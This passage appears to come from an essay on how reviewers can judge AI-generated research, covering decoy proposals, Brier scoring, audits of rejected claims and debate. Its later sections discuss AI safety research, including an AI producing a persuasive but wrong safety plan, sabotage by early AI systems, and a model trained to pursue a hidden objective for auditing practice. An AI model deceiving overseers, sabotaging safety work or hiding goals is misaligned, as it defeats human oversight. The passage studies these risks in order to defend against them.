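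Suppose the false share of proposals falls from 50% to 10%. Reviewers with a d′ of 1.2 and a neutral cutoff accept 73% of true links and 27% of false ones, so the false share of accepted links falls from 27% to 4%. If the reviewers relax and accept 88% of true links and half of false ones, the false share of accepted links still falls, to 6%. Relaxed reviewing is a problem mainly when a single false link could do great harm, because each false link now has a 50% chance of being accepted instead of 27%.

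The effect may be weaker for scientific hypotheses, because a reviewer can spend hours on a written argument and follow a checklist, while people searching an image scan it in seconds and may stop too soon. It is also reasonable for reviewers to be somewhat less strict with a more reliable system, since its links are more likely to be true. To measure the effect, a funder can keep the difficulty of the decoys constant and track how often reviewers accept them as the system improves.

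Decoys also make false links more common on the list. If 1% of the real proposals are false and decoys make up 5% of the list, about 6% of the whole list is false. Airports show screeners fake threats partly for this reason, and partly to give them feedback they almost never get from real bombs.

### Returning outcomes to reviewers

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people became more skeptical of a bad advisor only when they learned the correct answers. Reviewers may wait years to learn whether a hypothesis was right, so it helps if they write down a probability when they judge it. The record stops them from later remembering their view as closer to the result than it was.

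Weather forecasters have long used a simple measure called the Brier score. If a reviewer gives a link the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the link turns out to be true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who gave a false link 70% scores 0.49, while one who gave it 20% scores 0.04. If a reviewer really believes the probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. Reviewers therefore do best by reporting what they believe.

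Reviewers normally learn the outcomes only of links that someone tested, so they don't find out which rejected links were true. Testing a random sample of the rejected links would let them estimate how many true ones they missed. If they rejected 100 links and two of ten chosen at random were true, the best estimate would be 20 true links missed. But the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 56, so the funder would have to combine results from several rounds to get a more precise estimate.

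### Research that no one can soon test

Some hypotheses can't be tested for a long time. It takes decades, for example, to learn whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 80. Some AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has a similar problem. No one can fully test a method for controlling systems far more capable than today's until such systems exist, and by then a failure could be disastrous.

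Other safety research has results that people can measure quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Reviewers could compare the models' behavior before and after, so they didn't have to decide which methods sounded right. Without such measurements, reviewers have much less evidence to use. The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed about proposals only slightly more often than chance until they discussed them.

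John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes how this could go wrong in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Suppose a company asks an AI system how to make a much more powerful system safe. The AI produces a plan that looks good but is wrong, and the company's staff can't tell. They build the more powerful system and rely on the plan. This can happen without the AI deliberately deceiving anyone. Wentworth thinks this kind of failure is more likely than sabotage by an early AI system, and that research on preventing sabotage therefore misses most of the danger.

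The argument assumes that reviewers can't recognize bad safety research and that no experiment will expose it in time. Evidence from other fields supports the first assumption, since expert reviewers often accept false findings and good explanations can make people more willing to accept a claim. The second is less certain. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical safety research, which people can check partly by experiment, from conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate. He suggests automating the empirical work first and using its results to help with the conceptual work. This could give reviewers better tools before they have to rely on arguments alone, but only if the methods that work on current systems also work on stronger ones.

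Reviewers should be much stricter about proposals that won't be tested after review. If 10% of proposals are true, and reviewers accept 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, 82% of the accepted proposals are false. With drugs that can be checked by a cheap laboratory test, this wastes some experiments, but a safety method that a company will rely on immediately probably doesn't work.

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose dividing research into smaller claims that people can check, and labeling each claim to show whether a computer has proved it, AI agents have reviewed it, or a person has read it. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers had accepted and publish the error rate. A field would let AI reviewers decide on their own only where these audits showed that they did no worse than people. The sample has to be random for the error rate to be reliable. *AI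 Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) uses AI reviews to help choose which AI-written papers people should read. This saves time, but an error rate based on those papers would be misleading if the AI reviewer overlooked the same errors in every paper.

Small claims are easier to check automatically. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers in a paper to the experiments they came from. It compares each number with nearby decoy values, so that a chance match doesn't count as support. Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were traceable. But it certified only 23% of the numbers, and most of the others were also traceable, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of an error. A certificate shows only that the number matches the records, not that the experiment was sound or that the conclusion follows. A safety argument can also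 fail at a step that contains no numbers.

Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that it is easier to expose a false argument than to defend one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the stories, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the honest debater could often quote the evidence because the answers were in the stories, and there is no such text for a debate about how a future AI system will behave.

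Reviewers can also practice on safety problems with known answers. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it, and three did. A model like this can serve as a decoy for safety research because its makers know what is wrong with it. They could also ask AI researchers to write convincing reports that the model is safe and count how many reviewers accept them. The count would be imprecise with only a few such models, and it would cover only the kinds of flaw that people already know how to create.
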